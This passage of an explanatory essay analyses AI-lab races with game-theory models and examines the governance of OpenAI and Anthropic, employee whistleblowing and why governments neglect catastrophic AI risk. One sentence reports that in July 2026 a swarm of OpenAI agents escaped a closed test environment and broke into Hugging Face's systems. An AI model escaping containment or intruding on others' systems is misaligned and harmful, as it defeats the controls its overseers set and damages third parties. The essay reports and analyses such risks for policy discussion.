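Safety requirements have a similar limit. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing harder, raising research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The September 2026 accord provides for safety audits but no speed limit, so in this model it would not slow the race.

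Adding labs also raises the risk, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures rest on the assumption that more labs add danger only if they go faster. If each new lab also brings a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Contrary to the usual worry about openness, labs in Gan's model would all slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab published its research findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late and incompletely, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

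### Can one firm slow the others down?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer path, because its competitors then slow down too. The commitment has to be credible. In the two-firm game with D at 100, each firm would like its rival to believe its promise of caution, but would then do better by breaking it.

Gan is less optimistic. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times the rest of each lab's business. If it is worth less, the rivals speed up. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow down only part of the way to that level. A single lab's restraint therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, which is one reason a firm might ask for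 such a rule.

### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

If racing is the better choice for each firm whatever its rivals do, a promise to slow down will fail unless somebody can enforce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this case for racing and then rejects it. Its objections are that people overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The same dispute arises over races between states.

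Others argue that the race is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, and the rabbit if not. AI firms in this position would each choose caution if they could be sure that the others would too, so they would need reliable inspection more than penalties.

The argument treats caution as not building the system at all. Suppose the prize is again 100 and the chance of disaster is p, whether one firm builds or both do. A firm whose rival holds back gets nothing if it also holds back, and 100(1 − p) − pD if it builds. Holding back is better whenever

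p > 100 / (100 + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to make building not worthwhile for a firm whose rival holds back. But if the rival builds, the risk is there anyway, and a firm that also builds at least has a chance of the prize. So each firm wants to build if the other does, and to hold back otherwise.

This assumes a second builder adds no danger. Suppose one firm building alone creates a 10% risk and D is 900. If a second builder would raise the risk above about 15%, a firm does better to stay out even when its rival builds.

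Changing one number in the original two-firm game also turns it into a stag hunt. If D is 100 but a firm hurrying alone creates a 25% chance of disaster instead of 15%, hurrying against a cautious rival yields 35, less than the 42.5 from joint caution. Against a rival that hurries, caution yields −10 and hurrying yields 5. Most of the danger now comes from the first firm to hurry, so the second adds little more by hurrying too.

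The kind of catastrophe determines which version is more realistic. If a single uncontrolled system could cause the disaster, one reckless firm may create most of the risk, as in the stag hunt. If the danger is misuse, each additional model with weak safeguards may give criminals another chance, and the second firm's haste could matter as much as the first's.

The answer also depends on who bears D, the loss from a disaster. Someone who has human extinction in mind will easily accept that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. But for shareholders whose company is worth as much as the prize, D is 100, and they would prefer to hold back only if the risk exceeded 50%. So the stag hunt describes firms whose leaders care about far more than the share price, or firms facing a very large risk.

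The value of winning the race is also uncertain. A RAND report sets out two views, one that rivals will imitate an early leader in AGI and erode its advantage, and another that the leader could stay ahead permanently. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. If a lead counted for half as much, the model's chance of catastrophe from racing would fall from 75% to 49%.

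In all the games so far, firms choose once, but in practice they can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

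Suppose the profits of two evenly matched firms would grow by 10% a year if both raced, but safety research can keep up with only 60% of that speed. If both slowed down enough for safety research to keep up, each would give up four percentage points of growth. Both would still be better off slowing down together if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than 4% a year. They might race anyway, because a firm that moves faster than its rival takes business from it.

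Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing and find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't rule out racing, even when safety can almost keep up with firms moving at full speed.

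Fudenberg and Koh's result on information is nearly the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues'. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, so they can't respond to what they learn about a rival later, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can resume racing as soon as they see a rival do so. That threat is weaker if a firm can hide a new model for a while before releasing it, because a longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and so gain more from racing.

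## Do mission, reputation and employees make firms more careful?

Most models of racing assume that firms care only about their own gains and losses. Askell and colleagues mostly make the same assumption, but as a worst case. They don't find it plausible, because companies consist of people who care how their products affect others, and they warn that treating firms as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

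A firm might try to prevent harms it will never pay for because its leaders believe in a mission that includes other people's safety. This works only if those leaders keep control when caution becomes expensive. A firm might also take care because it fears for its reputation, provided that customers, investors or voters can tell how careful it is and can punish carelessness. Or its employees might insist on care, if they know about the danger, are free to object and would be hard to replace.

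### How much would the leaders have to care?

In the invented example of the trillion-dollar firm, releasing a model earned $20 billion and created $50 billion of expected harm, of which $49 billion fell on outsiders. Suppose the firm's leaders treat each dollar that outsiders lose as if the firm had lost a dollars. In billions, they will hold the model back if

1 + 49a > 20

so a must be above about 0.39. Leaders who cared about a stranger's loss 40% as much as their own firm's would refuse to release the model. They would also buy the $10 billion of extra testing, for which the threshold is the same.

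Competition makes this condition much harder to meet. Suppose a rival will release a similar model anyway, so that holding back prevents only a fifth of the harm. The condition becomes 0.2 × (1 + 49a) > 20, which requires a to be above 2. Even leaders who cared about strangers as much as about their own firm (a = 1) would go ahead. They would hold back only if doing so prevented at least 40% of the harm.

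### Why would a firm want workers who believe in something?

A mission can offset its own cost by attracting staff. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, 2005) studies organisations such as schools, whose workers value the purpose of their work as well as the pay.

In their model, a project succeeds with a probability equal to the worker's effort e, and that effort costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, who also gets a bonus b for it. The worker therefore chooses e = b + θ. If basic pay is enough to keep the worker, and θ is no larger than π, the employer does best by setting

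b = (π − θ) / 2

Suppose π is 0.6. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. If θ is 0.2, the bonus falls to 0.2, the worker succeeds 40% of the time, and the employer's expected profit from the project rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

So even a selfish owner has a reason to adopt a mission that good researchers share, and to keep it once they have joined. Besley and Ghatak find that workers choose employers whose mission they share, and that this can make an organisation harder to change. That may be a drawback in a school, but at an AI firm it could protect a safety programme from a new manager.

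However, θ can apply to any purpose. A researcher who believes that advanced AI will soon cure cancer will also work harder for a smaller bonus, and may resent delay. The theory predicts that believers will be devoted to their firm's mission, but this devotion makes them cautious only if they think the mission requires caution.

### Who can enforce the mission?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. From 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled and that capped investors' returns. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who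 had removed him left.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run OpenAI without the staff. The employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But the directors never publicly identified a dangerous system, so the episode doesn't show that the staff would have chosen money over safety if they had clearly faced that choice.

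In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control. It dropped the plan to end that control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a revised restructuring in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues.

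But the cap on investors' returns disappeared, and the Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The Foundation can spend that money on charity, but it is also supposed to insist on delaying a release when that is needed, and a delay could now reduce its wealth.

Anthropic went further in separating control from money. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but elects a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It therefore has to act through the directors it chooses.

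The Trust also has less control than its board majority suggests. Four of the seven seats belong to it. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, explains that one of the four directors can't join or leave without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

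For most of 2026 the Trust's directors could not outvote the other directors anyway. They gained their majority on 14 April, according to Parallax's *the trust*, an anonymous blog post. One of them resigned in May, and loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. loops also notes that the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders couldn't check how someone might dissolve the Trust.

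### Does a stock market listing change this?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. The new shareholders can't vote to abandon the mission, because Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

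Being a public benefit corporation also gives a company's directors some protection. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. But a company has wide latitude to decide what counts as a public benefit, and its directors are allowed to put safety first but don't have to.

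Investors can still influence the firm through the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. A lower price makes raising money more expensive and reduces employees' wealth. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, so many now have a daily reminder of how investors judge their employer's decisions.

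Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so a year of revenue at that rate would fall just short of the amount due.

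However, Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion from the offering, which together would cover the next year's commitments three times. The listing therefore makes a pause of several months easier to afford, but the contracts make a pause of several years very hard unless customers keep paying for the existing models.

The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken the selfish motive for taking risks. In the earlier example, the founder's selfish caution outweighed the gain only if she valued her own life at more than $400 billion. If she kept a fifth of the gain, the threshold would still be $80 billion. She might also want the rest of the money so she could give it to good causes.

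### What can a reputation protect against?

A business that buys an AI system worries about leaked data, wrong answers and lawsuits. Such worries affect sales. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, note that some suppliers have promised customers unlimited compensation to keep selling. They express the value of an AI investment as

E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how much the return could vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. A supplier with a record of accidents looks worse on both terms. But Moreira Tomei and colleagues specify that E(X) is a private return, which leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it. A model that slightly raises the chance of an epidemic is as good a purchase as before, unless the buyer expects to be sued or shunned for using it.

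Reputation does least to make firms careful about harms that have never happened, because careful and careless firms have the same record. Suppose one firm runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year and another runs a 5 in 1,000 risk. After five years there is a 97% chance that neither has had a catastrophe, so customers who go by the record can't tell them apart.

Tests, smaller accidents and lawsuits can give some warning. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. But outsiders need evidence about the danger, and the firms hold most of it.

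An accident at one firm can also damage the rest. Most people can't tell one developer's safety practices from another's, so they may conclude that the technology itself is dangerous. A legislature that responds with a licensing law will probably apply it to every developer. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, Amodei, who runs a competitor, called on the whole industry to slow down.

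A shared reputation gives each firm an interest in its rivals' safety, but it also weakens each firm's reason to pay for its own. Suppose a serious accident at any one of five firms would cost each of them $20 billion in lost business. A measure that lowers one firm's chance of such an accident by 10 percentage points is worth $10 billion to the industry but only $2 billion to the firm that pays for it. The firms would gain by inspecting one another, as American nuclear operators began to do after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

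If customers can tell which firm caused an accident and switch to a competitor, the careless firm loses more and its rivals may even profit. This punishes carelessness more heavily, but it gives rivals much less reason to help prevent the accident.

### What can employees do?

Employees often learn of a danger before any customer or regulator. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow, because these mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

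The signatories asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked the companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

They made the first request because OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who signed the letter, had refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them in May 2024. Embarrassment worked quickly in this case, where the practice was easy to understand and OpenAI lost little by ending it.

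A second open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out in July 2026, two months before Amodei published an essay with almost the same title. The timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced him.

Employees can also leave. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of OpenAI's long-term safety team in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic. Besley and Ghatak predict this sorting. When people leave a firm because it is careless, it loses the staff most likely to object, and the firm they join was probably more careful already. If the careless firm is the more likely source of a disaster, the total risk could go up.

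A resignation can still inform outsiders. Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, counts resignations by leading researchers among the causes of the industry's reckoning in 2026. One of those who resigned was an Anthropic engineer who saw a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Outsiders pay attention partly because people who give up a well-paid job have less reason to exaggerate than a company or a campaigner. But a resignation can't stop a project unless the person is hard to replace or many others follow. In 2023, OpenAI's staff acted together and reversed the board's decision to remove their chief executive.

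A listing can both strengthen and weaken this power. Someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign. But most of an employee's shares stay locked up for months after the listing, and a public warning could reduce their value.

### What happened when restraint became costly?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's structure would come if the public benefit became costly. One such test had already happened. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up.

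Anthropic withdrew that pledge on 24 February 2026, in the third version of what it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). According to Parallax, under the new rule Anthropic would stop only if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was material.

Anthropic's main reason was that safety is a collective action problem. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The same reasoning applies to any mission-driven firm whose rival will release a similar model anyway. Its restraint would prevent little of the harm, so even leaders who care a great deal about outsiders will not give up much to hold back.

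The company had other reasons too. Evidence about whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold was often ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Politicians in Washington had little interest in regulation. The old policy also gave staff a reason to keep quiet about what a model could do, because admitting that it had crossed a threshold might trigger a pause. This last problem would affect any rule that lets a firm judge its own systems and then penalises it for finding them dangerous.

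These are serious arguments, but most could have been made in 2023. Economists had by then been writing about collective action for decades, and Anthropic already had competitors. The policy had always allowed for revision, including if other developers did not make similar commitments, although some outsiders say employees had assured them it was binding. By 2026, however, the policy had become more costly to keep. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of that year was 13 times its revenue in the same period of 2025.

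A company would have dropped the pledge whether it gave in to commercial pressure or sincerely concluded that pausing alone was useless. A sincere company should then press for a rule that binds everyone, and Amodei's September 2026 essay did call for common standards and international cooperation. Ramos suspects that such proposals could serve the industry by heading off government regulation. In any case, she objects to leaving the judgement to firms that profit from the product.

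The pledge had some effect before Anthropic dropped it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the retreat from firm commitments but credits the policy with modestly stronger safeguards at Anthropic and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. California and New York later wrote the idea into law. The mission changed behaviour at Anthropic and other firms where the changes required fairly little sacrifice, but it did not preserve the promise to stop.

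### Can a mission be a reason to race?

Askell and colleagues expected motives other than profit to push firms towards care and only rarely against it. But a firm that believes it is the safest developer has a moral reason to lead as well as a commercial one. Suppose its model carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and its rival's would carry 0.3%. If customers will use only whichever model arrives first, the safer firm cuts the risk from 0.3% to 0.1% by hurrying to release before its rival.

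The argument fails if customers use both models, since the risk then rises to about 0.4%. It also fails if the safer firm has to skip so much testing to win that its own model becomes as dangerous as the rival's. Several firms can each believe they are the safest, though at most one is right. Kreps describes Silicon Valley as a bubble in which people sincerely believe their work is for the good of humanity, so sincerity is poor evidence of which firm is safest.

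Distrust of rivals can also make a mission dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams took fewer precautions when enmity, or dread of a rival's success, was high. A founder who wants to save the world from a careless competitor could feel more enmity than one who only wants to be rich, and so accept more danger to win.

The case for leading depends on how a firm uses its lead. A firm that races for the sake of safety should be willing to use its lead for extra testing, and to say beforehand when it will do so. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace its training and releases for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. He attached no condition about rivals. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read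 the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone. If a competitor catches up and Anthropic can't show that its next model is safe, Amodei's promise requires the company to wait, but the rule it adopted in February would let it continue.

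## Why would governments neglect the same risk?

A firm may break its promise to wait because it fears that a rival will go ahead. A government could remove that fear by making every firm wait, but it would need a reason to do so. The political economist Michael Munger argues in The Daily Economy's *Government Failure in One Lesson* that political actors, not "the state", make the decisions. Voters choose politicians, politicians pass laws and budgets, and officials carry them out. Each group may have reasons to neglect a rare disaster.

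### Why would a voter study the danger?

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that a sensible voter stays ignorant about most policy, because learning takes time and one vote almost never changes the result.

Suppose one party's policies would lower a voter's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but she would have to read for a week to find out which party that is. If she values her life at the usual $10 million, that party's victory is worth $10,000 to her. But if her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, voting for the right party is worth only a tenth of a cent to her.

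The argument is weaker for a voter who cares about other people. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion to 340 million Americans, so a correct vote is worth $340,000 to the country on average. If she cares about a stranger 1% as much as about herself, the vote is worth $3,400 to her, enough to justify a week's reading.

A voter has to choose between whole programmes. The candidate with the better AI policy may have a worse one on taxes or hospitals, or the parties may have no clear AI policies to compare. Politicians therefore do better by promising things that voters notice without studying them.

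### Do voters reward prevention?

Much of the evidence comes from floods, storms and fires. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,000 counties. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, and tested whether the president's party did better in counties where either kind had risen. They controlled for each county's usual leanings, the national swing, recent damage and the party's previous vote.

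Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share in a county, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49 million of damage in the next cycle. Each dollar saved about $7 in that cycle, or about $15 counting later years. These are averages over past projects, so the next project might save less. Despite these estimated savings, the government was spending $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

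"Myopic" is a slightly misleading word for these voters. They rewarded relief about as much two years before an election as just before one, and they ignored preparedness projects even when a president had started and finished them within one term. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect. Voters know what the government has done for them when they receive a cheque, but they don't know how much damage a levee has prevented.

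There are exceptions. After the attacks of September 11, the government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger could see. But concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which exaggerates the fall, but the fall is still large for a city that had flooded three years before.

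In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the idea that voters don't want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. The researchers also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Respondents rewarded spending on prevention 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. A second survey in 2023 again found a strong preference for prevention, so the Covid-19 pandemic probably doesn't explain the 2021 result.

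Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on general-election ballots. That is 82%, compared with 75% for all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. Eleven votes are too few to prove that prevention is especially popular, but they are evidence against the view that the public dislikes paying for it.

Both pairs of findings can be true. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had spent, but real voters seldom find out. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention, so voters never learn whom to reward. A study described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) likewise attributes opposition to a lack of information about the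 benefits rather than a lack of experience with disasters.

The problem is worse for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year and a president's policy halves it. The policy would prevent a disaster in about one four-year term out of 500. In the other 499, the president would have no results to show for the money, and even an expert couldn't tell in which term the policy had prevented a disaster.

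### What does an official gain by acting?

Unelected officials depend on elected politicians for money. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with it. The agency is usually the only supplier of its service, and it knows its costs better than the legislature does. It can therefore offer a complete programme at a single price, which the legislature must accept or refuse.

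Suppose the legislature values the Qth safety inspection at 100 − Q thousand dollars, and each inspection costs $60,000. The best number is 40, because every inspection after that costs more than it is worth. But the legislature will accept any programme whose total value covers its total cost. The average value of Q inspections is about 100 − Q/2, and

100 − Q/2 = 60

when Q is 80. The agency therefore proposes 80 inspections, twice the best number, and the waste on the second 40 cancels the gain from the first 40.

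Under Niskanen's theory, an AI safety agency would do too much, and its head would exaggerate the danger to get more money. Governments could still neglect the risk, because the agency can only grow by producing things that legislators can count, such as inspections and reports, and nobody can count the disasters that didn't happen. Until such an agency exists, no official's budget depends on the risk at all. Niskanen later revised the theory, accepting that officials care mostly about the part of the budget they can spend as they like.

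Officials also try to avoid blame, and drug approval is the standard example. A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a good one. When a drug injures people, doctors can often trace the injuries to it, and the victims can testify. A patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval may never have heard of it.

In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. She became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress made drug approval harder. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the flow of new drugs without making them noticeably better, although others have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. In a 1974 speech to the National Press Club, the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt,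 said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while the hearings criticising approvals were too numerous to count.

This bias can change when people harmed by delay organise. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested outside the agency's headquarters, and the agency sped up access to experimental treatments.

The same desire to avoid blame can make an official careless about catastrophes. Suppose she expects 1 unit of blame for delaying a popular product and 100 units for approving one that causes a scandal or a catastrophe. If a drug has a 5% chance of causing a scandal, approving it carries 5 units of expected blame, so she delays it. If an AI model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, approving it carries only 0.1 units, so she approves it. The AI developer and its customers would also complain about a delay immediately,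 unlike patients who don't know that a delayed drug could help them.

An AI catastrophe could be a million times worse than a drug scandal, but an official's blame can't grow in proportion to the harm, because she can lose her career only once. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold her accountable. She is therefore judgment-proof, much like a firm that can't pay for the harm it does.

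### Familiar harms and unprecedented ones

A government can regulate too much and too little at the same time. A rule that costs $1 billion a year and saves ten lives costs ten times the usual value per life, but it addresses deaths that people have seen before, and a minister can meet the families. Spending the same $1 billion to reduce the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but nobody could identify a person it had saved. A politician who wants credit, or an official who fears blame, will prefer the rule that saves ten lives.

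Honest misjudgement can have similar effects. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, argue that regulators misperceive risks much as other people do. Voters pass on their own errors by choosing politicians who share them, and regulators don't bear the consequences when a bad rule hurts somebody else. Viscusi and Gayer cite a review of behavioural economics articles that proposed paternalistic policies, 95.5% of which contained no analysis of policymakers' cognitive abilities.

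They add that private individuals have a stronger incentive to correct their mistakes because they bear the consequences. This is a good argument about someone choosing a refrigerator, but it doesn't carry over to a catastrophe, where the firm that makes the mistake suffers only a small part of the harm and the public can't opt out. Their evidence gives a reason to distrust regulators' judgement of AI risk, but not to trust the firms' judgement more.

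It is also unclear which way the errors will go. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can remember examples, and nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, contrasts such dangers with the overuse of shared resources such as fisheries. Societies can learn to manage a fishery through repeated experience, which rare catastrophes don't provide.

On the other hand, Viscusi and Gayer include an excessive dislike of unknown probabilities among the biases that affect policy. This bias could make regulators overreact to AI. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for a free-market think tank, Broughel warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" regulation, in which governments act before they understand the problem. But he accepts that existential risks will probably need special and perhaps more aggressive measures.

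A government may make the two errors at different times. It neglects the danger before a serious accident, then hurries to prevent a repeat, as happened with airport security after September 11. That is a poor way to prepare for a disaster that may be irreversible, or may differ from the accident that prompted the rules.

### Who pays when the whole world benefits?

Even a government that served its own voters perfectly could spend too little on reducing the risk, because much of the benefit would go to people in other countries and people not yet born. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, examined both problems in his May 2026 Giblin lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

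He describes the survival of the species as a global public good. Suppose each of four equal countries can run a safety programme that costs it $40 billion and prevents $100 billion of harm, shared equally among the four. A country that acts alone pays $40 billion to save itself $25 billion, so it doesn't act. If all four acted, each would pay $40 billion and save $100 billion. But each would do even better if the other three acted and it didn't.

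Warnings from scientists may not help much. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models people who each contribute to a common danger and are advised by an expert who cares about everyone's welfare. The expert wants each contributor to cut back more than self-interest would suggest, so has a reason to exaggerate. Contributors who can't verify the advice may ignore it and act on what they already believed. In the model, this happens when there are many contributors or the damage is fairly small. Few countries can build frontier AI and the potential damage is enormous, so warnings about AI have a better chance of being heeded than in the model's worst case.

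Future people are in a weaker position than foreigners, who at least have governments to bargain for them. Leigh points out that the unborn can't vote, sue, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them. Their interests count only as far as living people choose to count them, and standard economic methods can give those interests very little weight. Economists often discount future benefits by 3% to 5% a year. Leigh calculates that at a 5% rate, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

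Spending far more would be justified even without concern for future people. Jones's average estimate of 8.1% of American GDP leaves future generations out. If a government spends much less than the value its citizens place on their own lives would justify, it is failing its voters too, so the absence of foreigners and the unborn from the electorate can't fully explain the neglect.

Public spending looks very low by this standard. In 2023 the British government gave its new AI safety taskforce an initial £100 million, about 0.004% of a year's GDP. Spending 25 times as much would still come to only 0.1% of GDP.

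A small budget is evidence of government failure, though not proof. In about a third of Jones's calculations, the best amount to spend was zero. Budgets also leave out what a government makes firms spend. A law that required $10 billion of testing might cost the treasury only the salaries of a few inspectors. So a small budget is strong evidence of failure only if the rules are weak as well.

### Can democracy correct these errors?

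The economist Donald Wittman thinks public choice theorists underrate political competition. In *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), he argued that democratic politics has much in common with a competitive market. If a government neglects a danger that voters would pay to avoid, its opponents can win votes by pointing this out. Voters don't need to study the subject, because they can rely on parties, newspapers and campaign groups whose reputations they know. Voters and legislators can also discount the claims of an agency that always wants more money.

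Ignorance may also matter less in a large electorate than in one person. Suppose 900,000 of a million voters know nothing and choose at random, so that they split almost evenly. If the other 100,000 are well informed and favour the better candidate by 60% to 40%, their margin of 20,000 votes will almost certainly decide the election.

This works only if the ignorant voters' mistakes cancel out. If 52% of them favour the worse candidate, they give that candidate a margin of 36,000 and outvote the informed. Viscusi and Gayer argue that people's mistakes about risk often lean in the same direction. The rival politicians in Wittman's argument would also have to persuade voters that the government had done too little to prevent something that hasn't happened. They can point to the last flood when the risk is flooding, but for an AI catastrophe they would have to rely on expert opinion, tests and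 smaller accidents, which is harder, though not impossible.

A different reply is that officials are less selfish than Niskanen assumed. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates found that American public employees mostly worked hard, and that their own attitudes and their colleagues' example explained this better than supervision did. Kelsey resisted repeated pressure from thalidomide's manufacturer before she could expect any fame for it. Besley and Ghatak's argument about motivated workers also applies here, since an agency with a clear safety mission can attract good engineers for less than AI firms pay.

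Public spirit makes blame avoidance and empire-building less likely, but it can't replace a mandate. Even a dedicated official at an agency that protects consumers from misleading advertising can't stop a dangerous training run unless a legislature has given her the power.

Polls more directly challenge the idea that voters don't care. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, with majorities among both Democrats and Republicans. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In 2023, 72% already preferred to slow AI down, according to a poll listed by Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns for regulation.

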